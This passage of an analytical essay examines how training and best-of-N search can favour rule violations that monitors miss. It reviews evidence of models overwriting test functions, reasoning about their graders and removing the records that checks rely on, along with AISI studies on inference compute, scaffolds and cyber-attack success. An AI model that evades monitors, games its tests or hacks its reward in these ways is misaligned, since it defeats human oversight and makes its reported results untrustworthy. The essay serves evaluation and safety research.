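Suppose R = 1, C = 1 and g = 0.75. With a 90% chance of detection, a violation lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.15, so training discourages it. If the agent gets better at avoiding detection and the chance drops to 50%, the same violation raises expected reward by 0.25, so training encourages it. More training can therefore reduce safety, as Baum warns, even if the rules and penalty stay the same. A larger penalty delays the point at which training starts to encourage violations, but has no effect on violations that the monitor never detects.

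The blog post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying and stealing gives a model the same training signal as a penalty for getting caught at them. The post predicts that the model will learn to avoid getting caught.

Baum suggests, from a similar analysis, that training can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to justifying a violation, even if the reward never depends on the reasoning. Baum also concludes that extra training in good behaviour may not be enough, because a model that can distinguish such training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during that training. In Baum's view, a better monitor helps but leaves developers in a contest with their own models in which even one loss may be too many.

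These arguments concern what rewards favour, and a model may not learn all of it. It has to try a violation during training before it can be rewarded for one, and it might then learn a narrow habit instead of a general attitude to rules. There is some evidence that models do try violations and that they can learn more than a narrow habit. In *Steering RL Training*, which tests countermeasures to reward hacking, a small open model could earn its reward by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without countermeasures, it learned to overwrite the function within about 100 training steps in every observed run, and went on to do so 79% of the time. OpenAI describes something closer to a general attitude, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model infers what its grader is like and does what it expects the grader to reward. Partly trained versions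 of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

### From training to search

A search with a check shares most of Baum's premises, including a score that violations can raise and a monitor that misses some violations. But a penalty affects search differently from training. Training responds to average reward, so a large penalty on caught violations can outweigh the gains from missed ones. Best-of-N returns only the highest scorer, so once the penalty is large enough to keep caught candidates from winning, increasing it has no further effect. In the 5% example, an undetected violator would still win 63% of searches if the operator gave every caught violator a score of minus one million instead of deleting it. The risk then depends on how many violators the check misses and how many candidates the operator draws.

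A search also selects violations under a weaker condition than training does. Training favours a violation if it increases average reward after penalties. A search will return a violation that fails the check nine times out of ten, as long as it beats the honest candidates on the tenth. Baum warns that more training can make a model less safe. Similarly, in the table above, more draws make the winner less safe, although neither the model nor the check changes.

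In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio notes that a system trained by trial and error continues after training to behave as if rewards were still coming. Bengio uses "as if" to describe behaviour, without claiming human-like intent. Search, by contrast, does not change the model's weights, so its effects last only in the winning candidates and the archive, both of which an operator can delete. But if the operator later trains a model on the winners, the undetected violations among them become examples for it to imitate.

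The argument about motivated reasoning also applies to search. If samples that contain a certain excuse are more likely to break the rule, the excuse will be more common among the selected samples than among all samples, even though nothing in the pipeline scores the reasoning. A researcher who reads only the selected samples would overestimate how often the model reasons this way. Baum's point about models that distinguish one context from another applies whenever the check runs under conditions that differ from real use, but in a search no model has to notice the difference, as the Avida organisms showed.

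### Inferring a pipeline's behaviour from single samples

A tester can use single samples to estimate how often a model produces violations that the pipeline's check misses, but this requires a better way to identify violations than the check itself, which would count none of them. If the prompt and check stay fixed, best-of-N can raise this rate at most N-fold. For a search with 200 draws, a rate of one in 10,000 therefore limits the risk to 2%, while a rate of one in 200 gives no useful limit because the bound is 100%.

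A small test that finds no cheating can't rule it out in a large search. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that contradicted their instructions. Five models cheated in 88% of episodes overall. When the researchers added a sentence making clear which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. That is a very large improvement for anyone who runs an agent once. But if the true rate were 1%, 280 clean episodes would still occur 6% of the time, and a search with 200 draws would include at least one cheat 87% of the time. The 280 episodes were also spread over several models, so the evidence about each one is weaker. By the earlier rule of about 58 clean samples for each draw, clearing a model for a 200-draw search takes nearly 12,000 clean samples.

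No number of single samples can clear an evolutionary pipeline in this way, because its prompts change during the run. Single-sample tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent could have measured how often it falsely reported using tools, but they wouldn't have tested an agent two modifications later that no longer recorded the markers used to detect this.

A tester can't rule out evasion by reading samples and finding no plans to evade, because the pipeline may still return a candidate that the check misses, for the reasons given above. An evasive winner is also not by itself evidence that the model planned anything, and whether such a result counts as the model's propensity is a separate question. To find out whether planning played a part, a tester would have to compare samples drawn with and without information about the check, before any selection. Zhang and colleagues' observation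 about visible checking code suggests that the model's knowledge of the check may contribute to evasion, but without rates we can't tell how much of the evasion came from that knowledge and how much from selection.

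## Capability measured as a function of inference compute

The budgets so far have mostly counted attempts, but a tester can also let a model do more within each attempt by raising the number of tokens it may use. Most published evaluations set one token limit and report one score, so a failure can mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that it ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, measured how much this limit affects scores.

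Their main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has real software engineering problems, FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has hard questions from many academic fields. HealthBench grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The researchers added earlier AISI data from two cyber benchmarks. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model attacks a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The combined data cover 12 models, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks.

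The researchers made three changes to the usual set-up:

1. They raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The cyber runs had limits of 50 and 100 million.
2. They used context compaction. Whenever a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier steps with a summary, so a run could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once.
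3. They allowed up to 999 submissions per run. If a model kept submitting the same answer in different words, a second model ended the run.

Each model ran every non-cyber task five times without feedback, and every submission in those runs got the same neutral reply. It ran each task another five times with oracle feedback, where the reply showed whether the submission was correct and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, the oracle reply gave the number of points. Each model ran every cyber task five times, always with oracle feedback.

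### Success curves and plateaus

Let s be the credit a run finally earns, which is 1 if any of its submissions is correct and 0 if none is. On HealthBench, s is the highest score of any submission. Let κ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that credit. The run's curve is then

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The average of these curves over many runs is the cumulative success curve. At t = 1 million, it gives the share of runs that succeeded within their first million tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives a result for every smaller limit, provided the model would have worked the same way under that limit. The curve never falls, even if a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

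If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues test for this with the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The quantity g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as having reached a plateau if g is below 1, so that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

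The number of runs affects how strict this test is. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each model made 60 runs in each feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which is enough to rule out a plateau. The capture-the-flag tasks had 355 runs per model, so ruling out a plateau there takes two successes. The test also covers only the last doubling of the budget, and a curve that is flat there may rise again at larger budgets.

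### Where extra tokens helped

The table gives the average gains across models in percentage points. The gains overlap, so adding them up would count some successes twice.

| Benchmark | Usual limit and new limit (tokens) | Larger limit | Resubmission, no feedback | Resubmission, oracle feedback | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
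| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |

A larger token limit added about 12 points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, although the gains varied widely between models. On HealthBench, more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing, and all six models' scores plateaued within the usual limit. Resubmission still raised HealthBench scores, but 90% of that gain came within three submissions, which probably used few tokens.

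All six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had stopped, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

The researchers suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets a model search, revise its work or check it. Even then, a model can use them on the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models and found that extra tokens brought clear gains on easier benchmarks. On the hardest one, a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents had used the tokens to refine their initial strategy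 when they needed a different one.

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A low budget can hide this progress. To measure which tasks a model can solve at all, McFadyen and colleagues counted only those it solved in at least two runs, which excludes lucky successes. This rule is sensible for comparing models but unsuitable for predicting what a search will find. If a model solves a cyber task in 10% of runs, it has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, so the task will usually count as out of reach. With 50 runs, the model would have a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once.

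### Cyber tasks and time horizons

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports gains from larger budgets in tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Newer models gained more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

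Success rates in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI shows what this could mean for a safety decision with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million tokens if the trend continued.

A single long run is still affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A $10 run that works 5% of the time costs $200 per success, which may be cheap for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. As the token limit rises, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens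 mostly go to runs that have already failed.

The token limit also affects time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. AISI uses an 80% horizon, so a horizon of two hours means the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a human expert two hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post that accompanied the new study, estimates the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

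The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of any task AISI can test. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit for its regular measurements partly because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but measurements made under it understate what the models can do.

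A fixed token limit also affects long tasks more than short ones. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

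Even the best models don't complete it every time. In the May results, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If GPT-5.5's true rate is 30% and attempts are independent, ten attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time. But these networks had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to them, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies.

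### Two figures for the same software tasks

AISI's blog post and the full study seem inconsistent on software engineering. According to the post, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. In the full study, McFadyen and colleagues report gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The figures start from different baselines. Public tests of these benchmarks limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the researchers estimated how many tokens those limits would allow: about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The study measures the gain from the top of each range, while the post starts at 1 million, near the bottom. Both figures can be right if most of the improvement comes between 1 million tokens and the top of the range.

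For TerminalBench, the post's baseline is probably closer to normal practice. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but half the tasks have limits of 15 minutes or less. The study's small gain therefore shows that the most generous public limits are nearly sufficient, but most tasks have shorter ones.

Some of the measured gains could also come from exploits. TerminalBench counts a task as solved when the solution passes its tests, and Zhong and colleagues' audit showed that exploits can pass some of those tests. More tokens, more submissions and feedback on each submission would help a model find those exploits too.

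### Who picks out the right answer

The main weakness of the success curves is that, like coverage, they count a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct, even if no one could tell which one.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by rescoring the runs without feedback, using only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it. This can be true only of the last submission, because later submissions added 12.7 points on that benchmark. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

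Selection methods don't always reliably find the better answers among several runs. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, choosing the best of three runs by comparing them with the reference answer raised the score by 4.5 points. Without the reference, combining the same runs with a consensus method lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5.

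Oracle feedback solves this problem by giving the model information from the answer key. It made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback apparently helped by keeping models searching. Without it, 98% of runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept repeating its answer. With it, successful runs took slightly more submissions on average, so models weren't reaching correct answers sooner. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option.

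Feedback also clearly helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but the differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, models can run code, so they may already get much of the information they need.

Whether a test should include oracle feedback depends on what an attacker could check. An attacker knows that code for breaking into a computer has worked when they get in. If they have a copy of the target software, they can try thousands of versions in private, so oracle feedback is realistic, and crediting any correct submission fairly measures what they could achieve. Attempts against a live network are different because a failed one may alert the defenders.

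Someone who asks a model how to carry out a step in making a biological weapon has no comparable check, because testing each answer could take weeks of laboratory work. A score based on the last submission, or on the answer a realistic selection method would choose, is more informative here than one that credits any correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues similarly consider oracle feedback most realistic where code, formal proofs or tools can verify an answer, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

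The distinction also matters for tests of whether a model can evade oversight. If the tester reports after each submission whether the monitor caught it, the model can keep adjusting until a submission gets through. This is a fair test if the model would have many tries in real use and could see the monitor's results, but it overstates the model's ability to evade oversight if the first detection would end the run.

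### One long run or several short ones

A tester with a fixed token budget can make one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing their existing runs. For example, to simulate ten runs totalling 10 million tokens, they cut each run off at 1 million and counted the task as solved if any of the ten had succeeded by then.

At the full budget, ten short runs scored higher on average than one long run on all five benchmarks, though by under 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two and TerminalBench, the short runs took the lead only near the top of the tested range, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. They led from about 23,000 total tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam.

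Newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester who uses only best-of-N with short runs may therefore underestimate the newest models on long tasks, no matter how many runs the test includes.

The gain of 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam partly reflects how the study ended its runs. Fewer than one in twenty runs used up the budget, because most stopped after finding or repeating an answer. The study therefore often compared one run that stopped early with ten fresh starts. The estimates for ten runs are also imprecise, because the study had at most ten runs per model and task, and so only one group of ten.

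The largest gain, 28.3 points on HealthBench, may be partly an artefact. For this analysis, a run counted as successful if its best answer scored above 0.38, the median, so about half the single runs succeeded by construction. A cheap language model assigned the scores. Compared with two stronger judges, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.20 too high and a similar share more than 0.20 too low. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out on average. But a set of ten runs counts as a success if any one of them passes the threshold, so one overrated answer can turn a failure into a success, and underrating another answer can't reverse that.

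Suppose ten answers all deserve a score of 0.18. If the judge has a 17% chance of overrating each by more than 0.20, and its errors are independent, at least one will pass the threshold 84% of the time. The judge's errors tended to occur on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still explain some of the gain. This problem hardly affects Humanity's Last Exam, where the same judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

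### Whether a scaffold changes measured safety

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Other scaffolds might change how safely a model behaves as well as how much it can do. Gringras (2026) tested this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* with six models and 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests.

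Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, and another added a critic that reviewed the first answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model broke the question into parts, answered each part and combined the results. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. With map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%.

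Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The calls that answered the parts therefore received something closer to an open-ended question, although the final call received the full original. When Gringras restored the options in a set of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety thus came from the missing answer options.

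In a separate experiment, changing the format from multiple choice to open-ended shifted safety benchmark scores by about 5 to 20 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the shift may come from the different scoring methods.

ReAct and the critic have small effects on average but larger ones in some cases. On the bias benchmark, the critic made models better at saying so when a passage didn't contain the answer, but when the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A scaffold could also have opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of independent answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could not use an average across models to predict how a particular model will behave in a particular scaffold.

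These benchmarks measure everyday propensities rather than dangerous capabilities, so the results don't show how scaffolds affect a model's ability to attack a network or evade a monitor. The scaffolds were also basic and had no access to outside information. Gringras cites work by Rosser and Foerster in which an evolutionary search for safer scaffolds improved a safety measure by 79.4%. Scaffolds optimised for a particular score may therefore have much larger effects than these default scaffolds.

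### Whether a scaffold changes measured capability

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second used a planner, an actor that carried out the plan and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a full plan before carrying it out. Five models made three attempts at each question.

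The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software error at the model provider. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was 6 points.

Starace acknowledges that the comparison with ReAct is flawed, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The gap for Opus therefore reflects both the scaffold's structure and its tools. Opus did about equally well with the other two scaffolds, which shared the same tools, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Structure clearly mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested. On the easier questions, it scored far lower when it had to write a full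 plan first than with the planner, actor and rater.

Results on the harder questions did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Testers therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve. The AISI curves all come from ReAct-style scaffolds, so they may underestimate what the same models could do with a different scaffold.

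### Searches that these studies did not test

McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple and their results as a conservative lower bound. They did not test evolutionary search, or searches that branch adaptively from promising partial solutions, use a verifier to guide each step, or mix long and short runs. A long run with many submissions resembles evolutionary search in that the model can build on its earlier answers. But the model has only its own history to work from, and on most of the benchmarks the feedback showed only whether an answer was right or wrong, with no credit for partial progress.

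The studies also included few attempts per task. If a model fails a cyber task in all five runs, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. With ten failed runs, the limit is about 26%. A task with no successes in these results could therefore have a success rate of 5% per run, and a best-of-100 search would then solve it more than 99% of the time.

Gringras ran each question once in each set-up, mostly at a temperature of zero, and Starace used three attempts per question to estimate average accuracy. Neither selected the best of many outputs, so their results measure the effect of the scaffold alone. These studies did not measure how a model's safety changes when a scaffold also generates thousands of candidates and keeps the one that scores highest.

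## Whether a search-found exploit is the model's capability

Suppose a pipeline returns an exploit that its model writes in one attempt out of a thousand, and the developer has to decide what to say about it in the model's safety report. There are four plausible answers:

1. The capability belongs to the model, and search only reveals it.
2. It belongs to the whole system at a stated budget.
3. Selection is the main cause, so testers should assess the search process.
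4. Attribution matters less than what a particular actor could obtain.

### Search as a way to reveal what a model can do

The case for crediting the model with the exploit is that its weights stay fixed during the search, every candidate comes from the model, and selecting the best candidate adds no new ones. The exploit must therefore already have been among the model's possible outputs.

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning often make this assumption. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats coverage as a measure of a model's potential and concludes that a problem is probably beyond the model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary" if the model keeps failing over a vast number of attempts. *AGPO* (2026) also uses coverage to locate this boundary, because ordinary accuracy mostly shows which answer a model tends to give.

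The main objection is that these premises would credit nearly any model with any exploit, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability and could write nearly anything with unlimited attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* gives the example of a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per question, a model with 7 billion parameters answered every question correctly at least once. But random guessing among the 30 answers would get 99.9% of the questions right within 200 guesses each, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the model understands probability.

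### Comparing the model with random typing

A fairer test is how much more likely the model is to produce the exploit than chance. Suppose the exploit is 200 tokens long and each token is picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The probability of producing the exploit is then (1/100,000)^200, or 10^−1000. The model produces it with probability 10^−3, which is 10^997 times as likely. A best-of-1,000 search can add at most another factor of 1,000, because drawing N samples raises the probability of success at most N-fold.

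Random typing would eventually find the exploit, but nobody could run the search for long enough. A typist who had made a billion billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^36. The probability of 10^−1000 is for one exact text, and many other texts would work too. Even if half the tokens could be anything, the probability would rise only to 10^−500. Guessing therefore can't explain a working program of this length, though it can explain a correct choice among 30 answers.

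However, a 200-token program without an exploit is just as hard to type at random. Most of the 10^997 therefore reflects the model's ability to write working code, and very little is specific to the exploit.

The model also contributes much less when the search starts from a working program. For example, the eviction policy that kept every token was missing one short piece of code. A 200-token program contains 20,100 unbroken stretches of code. Even if deleting only one of them produces the exploit, random deletion will find it about once in 20,000 tries without a language model.

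Someone who blames the search can reply that the last thousandfold increase in attempts decides whether the exploit appears. If the model produces the exploit at a rate of one in a thousand, the pipeline finds it about 1% of the time with ten attempts and almost always with 10,000. But a change to the model can be just as decisive. If retraining lowered the rate to one in a million, 10,000 attempts would find the exploit only about 1% of the time.

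For rare exploits, the risk depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate per attempt, so a thousandfold change in either has the same effect. The rest of the model's advantage over random typing doesn't affect any real decision, because nobody is considering random typing as an alternative to the model.

### Where luck ends and capability begins

Some researchers require a degree of reliability so that they don't credit models with lucky hits. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring coverage with 2 to 32 attempts, because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when there are more attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum success probability to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires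 performance to hold up when a tester slightly rewords the request. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern across similar tasks, never the outcome of a single sample.

The one-in-a-thousand exploit would probably fail all of these tests. Even a set of 32 attempts would include it only 3% of the time. The tests make sense for a model that people rely on for correct answers, but an attacker who can check the results needs only one success.

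*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. Testers could adapt this measure to either purpose. The paper mainly reports it for τ = 20% and 80%, but a tester could choose τ to match a search budget. A search with N attempts has about a 95% chance of finding an output that occurs at a rate of 3/N. If τ were set to 3/N, the timing exploit would count as a capability for a budget of 10,000 attempts (τ = 0.03%) but not for 1,000 (τ = 0.3%).

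### Crediting the whole system

If the exploit counts as a capability at one budget but not at another, it seems wrong to attribute it to the model alone. The prompt, scaffold and token limit matter too. McFadyen and colleagues showed this for token limits with their compute curves.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) develops a similar idea for the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget. This set depends on the model, the method for picking tokens, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. They call training capability elicitation if it makes behaviours within the set more likely, and capability creation if it changes the set.

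They distinguish four kinds of behaviour by how hard it is to reach:

- **Basins:** the model produces the behaviour reliably in ordinary sampling.
- **Tails:** the behaviour is rare in one attempt but turns up in best-of-N.
- **Barriers:** the behaviour needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling can't reliably complete.
- **Unsupported:** the model can't produce the behaviour without new information, tools or further learning.

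Li and Liu still count making a rare behaviour common as elicitation, even if it raises a benchmark score sharply. The key evidence is whether the original model already produces the behaviour when given more attempts. To get past a barrier, developers have to change how the system generates its attempts, for example by using a search that keeps partial solutions.

By this standard, a best-of-10,000 search that returns the timing trick has elicited it, because the complete trick already appears once in a thousand attempts. An evolutionary search is harder to classify. In the earlier example, a result needs three changes, each with a probability of 1%. With 10,000 attempts, plain sampling has a 1% chance of finding all three, while a stepwise search is almost certain to succeed if each change raises the score. The search makes the result reachable in practice without changing the model's weights.

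But with ten million attempts, plain sampling would almost certainly find the same program, so with a larger budget the result would count as elicited instead of created. Each step was also already an unlikely but possible output of the model, given the program before it, so the search elicited every step and only the combination was new. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support is a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it. A safety report that gives the number of attempts, the search method and the evaluator would therefore be more informative than one that only calls the result elicited or created.

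Li and Liu's formulas also show how training could make a search-found exploit common. They consider training that rewards good outputs and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with the strength of the penalty set by a number β. At the optimum, for two outputs a and b,

log(new odds of a against b) = log(old odds) + (reward of a − reward of b)/β

An exploit that starts as one in a thousand programs becomes more common than honest code when its reward advantage exceeds β ln 999, or about 6.9β. At an advantage of 4.6β, the model writes one exploit for every ten honest programs, and at 9.2β it writes ten for every honest one. Under Li and Liu's definition, this drastic change in behaviour would still be elicitation.

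Crediting the whole system has a weakness, because developers often release only a model and other people build it into systems the developer never tested. A developer could truthfully report that its own system lacked a capability at the budget it tested, and readers would still learn little about what a better search could do with the model. Testing at several budgets helps, but nobody can try every scaffold and search method.

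### Blaming selection

The argument for blaming selection is that the same model produces the timing trick in 0.1% of single attempts but in almost every search of 10,000, so the search must account for the difference. Selection can also favour evasion that nothing planned, as the Avida organisms showed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's top-scoring agent had removed the records its check relied on. On this view, testers should assess the search process.

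Li and Liu come close to this view when they discuss barriers. They argue that developers shouldn't credit reward training alone for such gains, because new behaviour becomes reachable through the search, tools or verifiers used with it. But they don't claim that selection is generally the main cause, and they stress that a model's existing probabilities limit how far a reward can amplify an output.

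One objection is that the same reasoning works with the search held constant. If another model wrote the trick only once in a billion attempts, the same pipeline would return it about 0.001% of the time, and the difference in results would be entirely due to the models. Assessing one company's search process also has limited value when anyone with access to the model can write a different search program.

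### Dividing the credit

A natural compromise is to measure each component's contribution. Suppose a tester runs a weak model and a strong model on a dangerous task, both alone and with search, and gets these invented success rates:

| | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 20% |
| Strong model | 5% | 80% |

Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 5 points without search and 60 points with it. Adding search gives the weak model 20 points and the strong model 75. Both changes together add 80 points, and the tester can credit the stronger model with 5 of them if the model is replaced first, or 60 if search is added first.

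The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages what the strong model and search each add over the possible orders of adding them. It gives the strong model (5 + 60)/2, or 32.5 points, and search (20 + 75)/2, or 47.5 points. Of the 80 points in total, the strong model adds 5 by itself and search adds 20. The other 55 appear only when the two work together, and the Shapley value gives half to each, so the split is partly a convention.

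The split also depends on which weak model the tester chooses. If an even weaker one scored 0% both alone and with search, the strong model's share would rise to 42.5 points and search's would fall to 37.5, even though the strong model's own results hadn't changed.

Even the 55 shared points may not reflect any special synergy between the model and the search. They could come from a best-of-31 search if the strong model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the weak one in 0.7%, which would probably show up as 0% in a small test. Using the strong model instead of the weak one would then multiply the expected number of successes by about seven, and the search would multiply it by 31. The shared points arise because the tester measured the probability of at least one success, which can't exceed 100%.

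Any explanation of an exploit should also account for the evaluator. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman) reports that simple changes to the test environment lowered exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. The models were the same, so the reasoning that attributes exploits to selection would also attribute most of these exploits to the environment.

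The people who define the problem also contribute. Gideoni and colleagues improved a mathematical result far more by rewriting the problem than AlphaEvolve had by searching. NIST notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully because models can settle on unintended solutions that earn high rewards.

In the timing example, the pipeline almost never returns an exploit unless it has the model, the large search and the flawed timer. The Shapley value therefore gives each about a third of the credit. If a tester also counts the person who wrote the task, and the exploit needed that task, each share falls to about a quarter. The shares mostly depend on how many necessary components the tester lists, and they don't show which one would be easiest to fix.

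### What a given actor could obtain

An attacker who already runs the weak model with search succeeds 20% of the time, and access to the strong model would add 60 points. An attacker who can't run a search would gain only 5 points. Someone deciding whether to release the strong model doesn't need the average of these gains, 32.5 points, because it matches neither attacker's gain.

The main argument for putting attribution aside is that the harm depends on what an actor can achieve, and the actor doesn't care whether the model or the search deserves the credit. Shah and colleagues come close to this position on misuse, because they design their tests around the ways someone could cause severe harm.

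When evaluators test the protections around a dangerous model, they give the testers who attack it extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. A search budget larger than the expected attacker's would be another such advantage.

Testers have to guess the attacker's skill and budget. Shah and colleagues say that current attack tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledge that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The developer also has to revisit what caused the exploit when choosing a remedy, because limiting access to the model may stop an attacker but doesn't repair a broken timer.

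This approach also works better for misuse than for models that break rules on their own. When an agent cheats on ordinary work, there is no attacker, and the developer needs to know how often the model cheats without being asked.

### Why a search result is weak evidence of a tendency

Suppose one model uses the timing trick in 0.1% of its attempts and another in 10%. With 10,000 attempts, the pipeline returns an exploit more than 99.99% of the time with either model, so finding an exploit barely helps distinguish them. A single unprompted attempt that uses the trick is much stronger evidence, because the second model is 100 times as likely to produce it. A successful search shows that the rate is probably not far below one in 10,000, but even a rate of 0.1% is hardly a strong tendency to cheat.

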